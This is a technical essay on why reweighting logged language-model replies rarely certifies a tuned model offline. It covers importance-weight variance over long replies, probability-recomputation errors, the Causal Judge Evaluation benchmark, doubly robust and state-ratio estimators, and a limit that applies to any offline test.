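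*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) measures KL in the direction the theorem requires, and plots reward against it for a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for safety and a 1-billion-parameter model tuned to summarise posts. The charts stop at about 9 nats for safety and 8 for summaries, which would require roughly 9,000 and 3,000 logged responses per prompt. But the charts stop there because of how the paper estimates the best possible trade-off, which is by reweighting 10,000 responses per prompt from the starting model. The KL in such an estimate cannot exceed ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, however far apart the models are. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives this ceiling. The most uneven weighting of n samples puts all the weight on one, and its KL divergence from equal weighting is ln n.

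The training method affects KL even when the reward is the same. Both GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO, gained much less reward per nat of KL than *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert also describes PPO as using far more KL than best-of-N. Two candidates with equal rewards can therefore need very different amounts of logged data.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, removes the KL penalty for long reasoning because the model may have to move far from its starting point. As a result, old logs probably can't be used to evaluate many of the most useful candidates.

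### Real changes are uneven

In real models, c varies by position. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions of it tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions in the version trained with DAPO and more than 98% in the more tightly constrained version. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

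If the importance ratio of the token at position t has variance c_t regardless of the earlier text, the second moment of the whole reply's importance weight is the product of the factors 1 + c_t. For a given total of c_t, this product is largest when the change is spread evenly. In a 1,000-token reply where the c_t add up to 10, an even spread gives a second moment of about 21,000. If 20 positions have c_t = 0.5 and the rest have none, it is about 3,300. Concentrating the change in 2% of positions therefore reduces the second moment only by a factor of about six. If 2% of positions still have c_t = 0.5 in a 4,000-token reply, there are 80 such positions and the second moment is about 10^14.

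Response length matters less if the changes are mostly at the beginning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured the KL divergence at each position on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and found that it was largest near the start and then fell sharply. If a model had only learned a better way to start, its importance weight would stop changing after the first sentence or so. *Sparse but Critical* also found the largest average change at the start, but it found a smaller rise towards the end and large isolated changes throughout.

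Estimating the variance of the importance weights as (1 + c)^T, with c taken from the first few tokens, could greatly overstate it for a long answer. It is better to add up the divergences measured over whole responses than to extrapolate from a short stretch.

### What vocabulary size changes

The vocabulary size V does not appear in (1 + c)^T. If we replace each of the two words in the 55/45 example with 1,000 synonyms that both models treat as equally likely, the vocabulary grows from 2 to 2,000. Every ratio is still 1.1 or 0.9, so the weights have the same distribution as before.

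A large vocabulary allows large ratios because it contains rare tokens. Among 100,000 tokens, at least one must have a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less, so a candidate that strongly prefers that token can have a ratio of 100,000. Two such tokens allow a weight of 10 billion, more than the largest possible weight after all 20 steps of the Mountain Car problem. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it is useless for almost any reply.

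Rare tokens can also raise the variance of the weights. Suppose the old model writes a certain token with probability one in a million and tuning raises this to 1%. The ratio is 10,000, and the token adds 0.01²/0.000001 = 100 to the second moment at that position, while the KL divergence rises by only about 0.08 nats. Here KL better reflects how much the logs miss, since logs that lack the token miss only 1% of the tuned model's replies. But if the same change occurs independently at 100 positions, 63% of the tuned model's replies contain at least one of these tokens, compared with one in 10,000 logged replies.

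Extreme ratios can occur even when nobody has changed the model, because the program that generates responses and the one that trains the model sometimes assign very different probabilities to the same token. According to *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, training often broke down after a severe mismatch at a few tokens in a sequence, or even one. The importance weight is a product of the token ratios, so one ratio of 10,000 multiplies the weight by 10,000, even though an average over the sequence could hide the mismatch.

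### Truncated sampling

Many systems sample from only part of the vocabulary. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each position. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. If the old model's replies came from such a system, some replies that the tuned model would write cannot appear in the logs.

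The missing probability also grows with reply length. Suppose that at each position the tuned model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a token that the old system had cut off. The probability that a reply contains none of these tokens is 0.999^1000, or 37%, for 1,000 tokens and 1.8% for 4,000. The mean weight is therefore 0.37 or 0.018, no matter how many replies the retailer has. This makes the weighted estimate biased. A strict lower bound is still valid for non-negative rewards, but it can't usefully certify anything above 0.37 or 0.018, respectively.

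Dividing by the sum of the weights hides the gap, because the estimate then converges to the tuned model's average reward on only the replies the old system could have produced. This can be higher or lower than its true average reward. The KL divergence is also infinite here, which is partly why *Sparse but Critical* uses a bounded measure instead.

Importance weights will be too high if the logs store the old model's probabilities from before truncation, because these are lower than the probabilities it actually sampled with. Where top-p sampling removes 5% of the probability, the correct figure is the stored one divided by 0.95. If the candidate uses no truncation, skipping this correction at 100 positions makes the weight 169 times too large. This error could push a lower bound above the true value, and more data would not correct it.

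The retailer can avoid the missing replies by turning off truncation before collecting logs. It could also restrict the tuned model to tokens that the old system allows at each position, but then it would have to keep running both models.

### What the tests return when the sample is too small

With the cap in the truncated empirical Bernstein bound set to 100, about the best setting for Mountain Car, the capped weights in the 55/45 example average only about 0.012 at 4,000 tokens. Even with unlimited logs and a reward of 1 for every reply, this test couldn't certify a policy value above about 0.012.

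A cap K of e^20 (about 5 × 10^8) would recover more than half of the mean. But the last term of the bound subtracts about 8.6K/n at δ = 0.05, and reducing that term to 0.01 takes more than 400 billion replies. With any realistic sample size, the bound is close to zero or negative, so the test returns No Solution Found. The guarantee still holds, but the improvement rate is practically zero.

The t-test and the bootstrap estimate their margins from the sample. If the sample contains none of the large weights, both the mean and its apparent uncertainty are tiny. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with an example in which each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin. They use these samples to estimate the mean weight for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, which should be 1. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the estimate needs several thousand samples or more, but the estimated standard error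 stayed fairly small throughout, even while the actual error was large. The bootstrap has the same weakness because it only redraws values already in the sample.

They also prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the estimated variance is very probably below the tolerance. Real convergence can take arbitrarily long, so a small estimated variance doesn't prove that the estimate has converged. Their bound on that sample size is about 2 × 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters more in principle than in practice. The coin example is closer to what an engineer would see.

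Large simulations can also miss the tail. Sanz-Alonso uses 100 million draws to estimate the chi-square divergence between two normal distributions whose means are 3.5 standard deviations apart, and from that estimate derives a necessary sample size of about 10,000. The exact divergence is e^12.25 − 1, or about 209,000, which gives about 170,000 samples under the same theorem. The simulated estimate is most likely too low because the largest contributions come from values around 7 standard deviations from the mean of the distribution being sampled, and 100 million normal draws rarely get beyond 5.6.

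With non-negative rewards and ordinary importance weights, a narrow but wrong interval is usually harmless because it lies just above zero, and its lower end falls below any sensible threshold.

Self-normalised weights are more dangerous. In the 10,000-token example with 24,000 logged replies, suppose the reward is 1 for every reply with ln w up to 30, and 0 for replies that the tuned model favours more strongly. The tuned model's true expected reward is about 0.02. But the logs almost certainly contain only replies with a reward of 1, so the self-normalised estimate, a weighted average of ones, is exactly 1, with an estimated standard error of zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove the general version of this result. The old model's value is also almost exactly 1, so a test with a tolerance of 0.02 would accept the tuned model even though it nearly always fails.

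The estimate can also exceed the old model's value by luck. If five logged replies carry nearly all the weight and each has a 70% chance of success, all five succeed 17% of the time. The estimate is then close to 1, and a bootstrap of those replies often gives a lower bound close to 1 too, so the error rate is well above 5%.

Checking whether the mean weight is near 1 catches many of these failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest another check, which takes an expected share below 0.01 of the total weight for the largest weight as a sign that the sample is large enough. They also give a case where this check fails. Suppose the old model chooses evenly among a million replies, while the tuned model writes one of them half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among all million. That reply probably never appears in 10,000 logged replies, so every weight is about 0.5. No weight stands out and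 the effective sample size is the full 10,000, so only the mean weight, about 0.5 instead of 1, shows that half of the tuned model's behaviour is missing.

### When the quantity is a cost

Safety tests often need an upper bound on a cost instead of a lower bound on a reward, which reverses the effect of a missing tail. Suppose the retailer wants to certify that the tuned model reveals a customer's address in fewer than 2% of replies, but the true rate is 10%. The logs contain 10,000 replies of 4,000 tokens each, and the divergence is the same as in the 55/45 example.

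The mean weight will usually be about 0.005. Each reply is scored 1 if it leaks and 0 if it doesn't, so the weighted leak rate can't exceed the mean weight, whatever the tuned model does. The standard error of a set of non-negative numbers never exceeds their mean, so the t-test's upper bound is at most 0.005 + 1.645 × 0.005, or about 0.013, and the tuned model passes. A test of the difference between the two models' leak rates is no safer, because when nearly all weights are close to zero, the tuned model seems to have eliminated almost all of the old model's leaks.

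Capping the importance weights makes the problem worse because it lowers the estimated mean, so an upper bound based on it may be below the true mean. Truncated sampling has the same effect because some of the candidate's leaks never appear in the logs.

The retailer can avoid this by rewarding replies that don't leak an address instead of penalizing those that do. It scores each reply 1 if it doesn't leak an address and 0 if it does, computes the truncated lower bound on the expected score, and subtracts that bound from 1. The result is a valid upper bound on the leak rate, and missing tails and truncated sampling can only make it larger. With these 10,000 replies, the upper bound would be close to 100%, and the test would return No Solution Found.

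## Measured overlap between language models on logged responses

The sample sizes so far come from formulas, a two-word example and published divergences. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) checked reweighting directly for four candidate policies. They reweighted one model's stored responses to estimate each candidate's quality, then compared the estimate with the quality of the candidate's own responses.

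### The benchmark

They took 5,000 opening messages in English from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute every probability they needed. The logging policy was Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, instructed to be a helpful assistant. The candidates were:

- a *clone*, which differed from the logging policy only in its random seed
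- a *premium* policy, the larger Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters
- a *parallel-universe* policy, the original network with an instruction to imagine several versions of its reply and give the one that would help the user most
- an *unhelpful* policy, instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

All five sampled without truncation, so no candidate could write a reply that was impossible under the logging policy.

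GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and each policy's average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, served as its true value. The benchmark measures how well each method estimates these averages, which may differ from what people would prefer. A much cheaper model also scored every response, and most methods used its scores after calibrating them against a sample of GPT-5's. Landesberg and Narayan ran 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five sizes of the GPT-5 sample, with 50 random seeds each.

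| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | 38% |
| Stabilised weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, adjusted for length | 94.1% |
| Fresh responses, adjusted for length | 94.4% |

Guessing would get 50%, but a score below that is less strange than it looks. Five policies make only ten pairs, so a method that ranks the unhelpful policy first instead of last gets four of the ten wrong.

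The doubly robust methods start from scores for the candidate's fresh responses and use the weighted logs only to correct those scores. Their best result is slightly below the result from fresh responses alone, so the logs did not improve the ranking.

Excluding the unhelpful policy, the 95% intervals from stabilised weights contained the true value 99% of the time. But their average *interval score*, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for misses, was 0.57 on a scale where the true value lies between 0 and 1, compared with 0.06 for fresh responses. A certified test with intervals that wide would nearly always return No Solution Found.

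### Recomputed probabilities

To calculate importance weights, Landesberg and Narayan ran each stored response through a model and recorded the probability of every token, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. For the three candidates that really differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the 4,961 responses, or about 20 to 35 responses. The premium policy's weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude.

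More surprisingly, the clone's effective sample size was 26%. The clone has the same network and instruction as the logging policy, so every weight should be exactly 1 and the effective sample size 100%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest mismatched tokenisation and nondeterminism in the service that hosted the models, among other causes, but did not isolate one. They recomputed both probabilities in each ratio, so the 26% reflects differences between two recomputations. Any gap between the recomputed probabilities and those the model used when generating the response is a further error.

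That further gap is the familiar mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. According to *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025), the two programs add in different orders, often store numbers at different precision, and combine operations differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the effect on a token ratio. If the training program assigns probability p to a token, and the two programs' log-odds for it differ by ε, the ratio is p + (1 − p)e^ε instead of 1. With ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.001 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.095 for one with probability 0.1, so the error is concentrated where the model was unsure what to write.

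A token's recomputed probability is occasionally far from the probability it had when it was sampled. *LongCat-Next* reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the program that sampled them and as low as 0.01 when recomputed, while for other tokens in the same response the two values differed by only about 0.001. If the recomputed value goes into the denominator of an importance weight, one such token can make the weight about 40 times too large.

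Noise in the probabilities can push a weighted estimate up, which a missing tail cannot, so it is more dangerous for a lower bound on reward. Suppose the clone's errors in ln w were normal and centred on zero. An effective sample size of 26% would then imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per response, or 0.06 nats per token if a response has 400 tokens with independent errors. The mean weight would be about 1.95 instead of 1, because an error of +1.2 nats adds more to a weight than an error of −1.2 removes. A lower bound computed from these weights could be nearly twice the true value, and more data would not correct this. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this inflation if the errors are unrelated to the reward, but self-normalised weights have the problems described earlier.

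The remedy is to store the probabilities that the generating program used for each token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that correct weights require the program to return these probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they must describe the distribution after top-p sampling and any other processing. The candidate's probabilities should likewise come from the program that will serve it.

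A company that runs its own models can set up teacher forcing, but an outside auditor often can't. Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer it for their chat models, and found only one host of open models that offered it reliably.

### Why a higher effective sample size did not help

Landesberg and Narayan expected to make the importance weights usable by stabilising them. Their method sorts the logged responses by the cheap judge's score and replaces the raw weights with a sequence that only rises, or only falls, with the score. It then blends such sequences, optionally with equal weights, to reduce the variance.

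Suppose five logged replies, in order of score, have weights 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0. Their effective sample size is 1. The closest sequence that never falls is 0, 0, 1.67, 1.67 and 1.67, which has an effective sample size of 3. The effective sample size rises only because the method spreads the third reply's weight over the next two, and the data contain no new replies.

This kind of averaging is valid if the judge's score captures everything about a response that affects its reward. The test then requires only an estimate of how much more often the candidate gets each score than the model that produced the logs. But that estimate is computed from the same raw weights, so there is little data behind it if the logs contain almost none of the candidate's typical responses.

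In the benchmark, stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size to 95% for the parallel-universe policy, 82% for the premium one and 85% for the unhelpful one. At 85%, weights that average 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.43. A weighted average can differ from the plain average by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the rewards. The ordinary policies scored about 0.75, and rewards between 0 and 1 with that mean have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The stabilised estimate for the unhelpful policy therefore could not fall below about 0.57, although Landesberg and Narayan put its actual score at about 0.48.

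The same arithmetic probably explains why stabilised weights ranked policies no better than chance, yet had a typical error of only 0.025, about the same as fresh responses, when the unhelpful policy was left out. Weights close to 1 give roughly the logging policy's own average as the estimate for every candidate. That estimate is decent when the candidates are about as good as the logging policy, but it doesn't help tell them apart.

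In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Dutta, Liu and Tang argue more generally that researchers read too much into effective sample size. It is an approximation motivated by one estimator, self-normalised weighting. Its formula uses only the weights, so it did not account for half of the tuned model's behaviour in the earlier example with a million replies. A high value is even weaker evidence after someone has adjusted the weights to raise it.

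### The coverage-limited efficiency bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error of a weighted estimate. Choose any set 𝒯 of prompts and responses that are typical of the candidate. Let α be the probability that the candidate's output falls in 𝒯, and β the probability that the logging policy's does. With n logged responses,

$$\text{standard error} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}} \times \sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

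Suppose the retailer has 5,000 logged replies, and 90% of the tuned model's replies fall in 𝒯 but only 20% of the old model's do.

1. *Noise.* σ is the smallest standard deviation of the reward, within 𝒯, once the prompt and reply are fixed. If every such reply has a 70% chance of settling the complaint, σ is 0.46 and the first factor is 0.0065. This would be roughly the standard error with fresh replies.
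2. *Coverage.* 0.9/√0.2 is about 2, which raises the limit to 0.013.
3. *Shape.* χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two models' replies within 𝒯. If it is 99, the last factor is 10 and the limit becomes 0.13.

The retailer wants to distinguish 0.73 from 0.70, and a standard error of 0.13 is too large for that. Bringing it back down to 0.0065 would take about 400 times as many logged replies, or two million.

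The result follows because the variance of a weighted reward is at least the average of w² times the variance of the reward for a fixed response, and the average of w² over 𝒯 equals α²(1 + χ²)/β.

If a program checks answers and always gives the same answer the same score, σ is zero and so is the bound, even if the weights vary widely. The proof also assumes exact weights. Capping or stabilising the weights adds bias but can bring the standard error below the bound, so the bound doesn't directly explain why the stabilised estimates ranked policies so badly.

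### Target-typicality coverage

To estimate β, Landesberg and Narayan define *target-typicality coverage*. They score each response by its average −ln(probability) per token under the candidate, so less likely responses score higher, and find the score that 90% of the candidate's own responses stay below. Coverage is the share of logged responses that also stay below that score. They advise against relying on logged data when coverage is under 70%, a threshold they set for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 responses.

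The table gives the paper's figures for measured coverage and for the combined effect of the coverage and shape factors. The last two columns use the formula to split that effect between the two factors.

| Candidate | Target-typicality coverage | Combined factor | From coverage | From shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 80% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Parallel universe | 49% | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
| Premium | 19% | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |
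| Unhelpful | 26% | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

Only the clone passes the 70% threshold, but low coverage in this sense at most roughly doubles the standard error. Most of the loss of precision seems to come from uneven weights within the typical set. The parallel-universe policy, for example, has the best coverage of the three changed policies but the worst combined factor. The true factors may be larger than estimated, because an estimate from 4,961 weights that average 1 can't exceed √4,961, or about 70.

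The 55/45 example also shows why coverage is a rough guide. At 100 tokens, coverage is about 62%, which fails the threshold, yet the second moment of the weight is only 2.7 and reweighting would work well. If the models are swapped, so that the old one has probabilities of 55/45 and the tuned one 50/50, all replies of a given length are equally probable under the tuned model. Coverage is then 100% at any length, but at 4,000 tokens the second moment is about 3 × 10^17. A test should therefore check the raw weights as well, and Landesberg and Narayan's full list of checks includes the weights' effective sample size and tail heaviness.

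According to the paper's appendix, coverage must shrink exponentially with length. If tokens are independent and each adds δ nats of KL divergence, the logging policy's probability of producing an L-token response typical of the target policy is at most about e^(−kLδ) for some constant k. This argument works if "typical" is defined by the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It doesn't always hold for the surprise-based measure, as the swapped example shows.

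In the accompanying simulation, with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and exact weights, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400 for medium and large policy changes. The error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error of the estimate from fresh responses stayed near 0.01. For the smallest change, coverage was still above 70% beyond 100 tokens. Because the weights had no recomputation error, the simulation shows that length alone can make the estimate unreliable. In the real benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan could not separate the effect of length from that of recomputation error.

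### Ten decisions and 25 treatments

The weights can fail even without long text. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records to evaluate language models that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours the model reads a patient's measurements and chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The test set had 500 patients with about ten decisions each.

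The researchers restricted the model's output to the valid dose levels, which gave them the exact probability of each of the 25 combinations. Their main policy draws eight proposals from a model trained to imitate clinicians, then uses a separate network that predicts survival to choose among them.

| Policy | Effective sample size, of 500 patients | Step ratios that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without fine-tuning | 2.1 | 89% |
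| Selected from eight proposals | 1.9 | 47% |
| Small numerical model that imitates clinicians | 2.5 | 0.2% |

The cap limits each decision's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, but a single patient still accounted for about two thirds of the total weight for the selected policy. The numerical model, which writes no text, almost never hit the cap, but its effective sample size was hardly better. Pei and colleagues attribute this to small differences at each step that compound over a patient's stay.

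Some of the problem is specific to medicine. Nobody recorded the probability that a clinician would choose each dose, so the researchers trained a network to estimate it, and its errors affect every ratio. A company with its own language model could store the true probabilities. The hospital also can't try the candidate's treatments on past patients, whereas the retailer can generate new replies to old messages. A single treatment decision can multiply the weight by up to 20, far more than a typical token does.

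The study also illustrates how a test based on resampling could accept a candidate policy on little evidence. The doubly robust estimate put the selected policy 0.214 above the clinicians on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.091 to 0.300. That interval excludes zero even though the final weights give an effective sample size of about two patients. The fitted outcome model alone gives a difference of 0.118, so the weighted correction accounts for nearly half of the estimated advantage. For another version of the policy, the same estimator returned 1.022, which is outside the possible range. Pei and colleagues caution that their values are not established treatment effects.

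At a second hospital, they mixed each candidate with the estimated clinician policy until the weights passed overlap checks, and reduced the choice to five drug levels. The estimated advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Any certificate from such data would apply to the mixture, not the original candidate.

### Smaller changes and other logs

Apart from the clone, the candidates in *Causal Judge Evaluation* differed from the logging policy in size or instructions. None was a fine-tuned version of it, and they were probably much further from it than a model would be after a few training steps. The logs came from one model answering single messages, so the results don't extend directly to long reasoning, multi-turn conversations or data pooled from several models. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports the same collapse of weights towards zero, but its plot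 of the collapse uses simulated normal distributions rather than language models.

The closest evidence on small updates comes from training. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics while the copy that generated the answers lagged up to ten updates behind. The effective sample size of whole-response weights in each training batch declined at first and then collapsed. KL divergence then jumped and accuracy fell sharply. Weights between neighbouring versions can therefore be usable for a while. But a single batch is small and may miss the largest weights, and Huang and colleagues did not use the weights to estimate a policy's value. They note that the effective sample size can be below 100% even without lag, partly because the sampling and training programs differ.

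Reweighting can also work on a language model's logs when the policy chooses from a short list of options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates policies that choose a coaching system's tool and style at each turn, but not its wording. At most 0.29% of the ratios exceeded the cap of 50. The paper gives estimates for single turns, with no claim of an unbiased value for a whole conversation.

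## Whether a better offline estimator avoids the problem

The failures described so far come from importance weights, which an offline test doesn't have to use. Some proposed estimators shrink the weights, average them or replace them. But part of the problem comes from the logs themselves, and it affects any test that uses only logged rewards.

### A limit on every offline test

Let S be a set of responses that the candidate generates often and the logging policy generates with probability q. Suppose two worlds differ only in the rewards for S. In the good world, these rewards are all 1 and the candidate is better than the baseline. In the bad world, they are all 0 and the candidate is worse.

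1. The probability that n logged responses include at least one from S is at most nq.
2. If they include none, the logs look exactly the same in both worlds, so the test behaves the same way in both.
3. Accepting the candidate in the bad world is an error, so a valid test does it with probability at most δ. In either world, then, the probability that the logs include nothing from S and the test accepts is at most δ.
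4. The only other way to accept in the good world is with logs that include something from S, which adds at most nq.

Therefore

$$\Pr{}_{\text{good}}(\text{accept}) \le \delta + nq.$$

In the 55/45 example with 4,000-token replies, let S be the replies that contain the tuned model's favoured word at least 2,200 times. The tuned model writes such a reply about half the time, and the old model about once in seven billion replies. If replies outside S settle 70% of complaints, the old model's success rate is 0.70 in both worlds, while the tuned model's is 0.85 in the good world and 0.35 in the bad one.

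With 10,000 logged replies, nq is about 0.0000014. At δ = 0.05, no valid test can accept this 15-point improvement more than about 5% of the time. The retailer could match that rate by ignoring the data and accepting at random one time in 20. A year of logs at a million replies a day would raise the limit only to about 10%.

For replies of 1,000 tokens, the corresponding set contains those that use the favoured word at least 550 times. The old model writes such a reply slightly less than once in a thousand, so 10,000 logged replies would include about nine, and the inequality no longer rules anything out.

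The proof holds however the test works, even if it uses both models' exact probabilities and millions of unscored replies from the tuned model. A tolerance helps only if it exceeds the possible loss, which is 0.35 here. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) cite a related result that the mean squared error of any estimator grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. They add that many practical problems have structure that makes them easier. To get past the limit, a method has to assume structure that rules out the bad world.

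### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction R̂(x, y) of the reward for each response and uses the logs to correct it. For a single decision, each logged response contributes

$$\hat{V}(x) + w\,\big(r - \hat{R}(x,y)\big),$$

where V̂(x) is the average predicted reward of the candidate's responses to prompt x. The estimate is the mean of these contributions.

In the refund-and-voucher example, the new model offers vouchers in half of its replies, up from 20%. Suppose the predictor predicts that refunds settle 65% of complaints and vouchers 70%, but the true rates are 60% and 80%. The predicted value of the new model is 0.675. Refunds make up 80% of the logs, have weight 0.625 and do 0.05 worse than predicted, which lowers the estimate by 0.025. Vouchers make up 20%, have weight 2.5 and do 0.10 better, which raises it by 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.70,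 which is the true value.

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to sequences of decisions. Working back from the last step, they apply the same correction at each one and treat the estimate for the rest of the trajectory as part of the reward:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + u_t\big(r_t + \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

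Here u_t is the probability ratio for that step's action, V̂(s_t) is the predicted future reward in situation s_t, and Q̂(s_t, a_t) is the prediction once the policy has taken action a_t. The paper also allows discounting of later rewards. If the predictor comes from separate data and the ratios are exact, the estimate has the correct mean however bad the predictor is. A better predictor reduces the variance because the weights multiply smaller errors.

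The doubly robust estimator works well on standard benchmarks. On a 100-step version of Mountain Car with 5,000 evaluation trajectories, it was more accurate than importance sampling for all four target policies. When Jiang and Li used it to choose new policies by their lower confidence bounds, they got much larger improvements than with importance sampling. To check safety, they repeated the experiment with candidates deliberately trained to perform badly. At the same confidence setting and with 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust test was at least as safe as the importance sampling test.

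But they also proved a limit that applies directly to text. In a *tree-shaped* problem, each situation is the full history of what has happened, so no two histories lead to the same situation. If the reward comes at the end and nothing else is known about the problem, the variance of any unbiased estimator from one trajectory is at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \mathbb{E}_b\big[w_{t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(V(s_t))\big],$$

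where w_{t−1} is the product of the ratios before step t, V(s_t) is the candidate's true expected reward from situation s_t, and Var_t is the variance given everything before that situation. The final "situation" is the reward itself. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect predictor reaches this limit exactly.

For text most of the terms vanish, because appending a token has only one possible result. What remains is the variation between prompts and the noise in the reward:

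$$\mathrm{Var}_x\big(V(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_b\big[w^2\sigma^2(x,y)\big],$$

where σ² is the variance of the reward for a fixed prompt and response. The full importance weight is still there, squared. In the 55/45 example with 1,000 tokens, suppose every reply has a 70% chance of settling the complaint. Plain reweighting needs about 147 million logged replies for a standard error of 0.01, and a perfect predictor reduces this to 44 million. A factor of 3.3 is useful, but it doesn't change how the requirement grows with length.

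When a program scores the answers, the second term can vanish, and so can Landesberg and Narayan's bound, but the two-world argument still applies. Only a perfect predictor reaches the lower limit, and someone with a perfect predictor already knows the rewards for S.

#### Confident errors

Plain weighted estimates usually come out too low when the logs miss the candidate's typical responses, but a doubly robust estimate can come out too high. Suppose the retailer's predictor gives 0.9 to replies in S, but the retailer is in the bad world, where those replies earn 0. For the 4,000-token replies, the tuned model's predicted value is 0.80 and its true value is 0.35. Ten thousand logged replies almost certainly contain nothing from S, and nearly all their weights are close to zero, so the correction is also close to zero. The estimate stays near 0.80 with a small apparent standard error, and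 the tuned model passes a t-test.

The estimator is still unbiased over all possible datasets, but only because about one dataset in 700,000 contains a reply from S, and the correction in that dataset is enormous and negative.

Xiang and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. If the mean weight is close to zero, the doubly robust estimate keeps almost all of the predictor's error. In their simulation with normal distributions and 1,000 labelled samples, the average error at a large shift between the policies was 9.88. The standard deviation over 200 repetitions was only 0.02, so the estimates were all wrong by nearly the same amount.

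The original test's cap on large values doesn't carry over either, because r − R̂ can be negative. Jiang and Li note that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and they use normal approximations.

Another approach drops the weights and relies only on a prediction. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a generative model on logged trajectories to simulate what would happen if a different language-model agent acted in the same environment. This avoids the product of ratios, but the estimate depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the results of actions that the old agent rarely took. Jiang and Li describe this as the general weakness of fitted models, whose bias is hard to measure from the data.

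### Ratios between states

Liu and colleagues avoid the product in a different way. They weight each step by how often the two policies reach that situation, instead of by everything that happened on the way:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_c(s)}{d_b(s)} \times \frac{\pi_c(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)},$$

where d_c(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of time that the candidate and the logging policy spend in situation s.

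In their example, an agent moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of positions at each step. Suppose the logging policy moves clockwise 60% of the time and the candidate does so 40% of the time. Over 100 steps, the second moment of the trajectory weight is about 5 million. But each policy spends the same share of its time at every position, so the first ratio is 1. The weight is therefore 0.67 for a clockwise step and 1.5 for an anticlockwise one, however long the trajectory.

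The ratio of visits is usually unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition, which requires the candidate's visits to each situation to match the flow into it from the situations before. They look for the ratios that come closest to satisfying this condition on the logged steps. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 situations, the method was almost as accurate as running the candidate policy itself. With discounted rewards, it became more accurate as trajectories grew longer, while ordinary importance sampling became less accurate.

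Liu and colleagues show that the new weight for a situation and action is the average of the full trajectory weights over all trajectories that pass through them. Averaging smooths out extreme weights when many paths lead to the same situation. In text, the situation is the prompt plus every token so far, and only one path leads to it, so there is nothing to average.

In the earlier reply "Refund sent", the state ratio after "Refund" is just that word's token ratio, 1.5. Multiplying it by the ratio for "sent" gives 2.4, the importance weight of the whole reply. In general,

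$$\frac{d_c(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{d_b(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})} = \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} u_i.$$

Since the reward arrives after the last token, the weight that matters is the full product.

Treating different texts as the same situation would allow separate paths to rejoin. For example, the retailer could merge all replies that have offered a refund by a certain point. Jiang and Li derive a lower limit for problems in which different histories can lead to the same situation, which are easier than tree-shaped ones. But the retailer would have to assume that the differences it ignores don't affect the reward.

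### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

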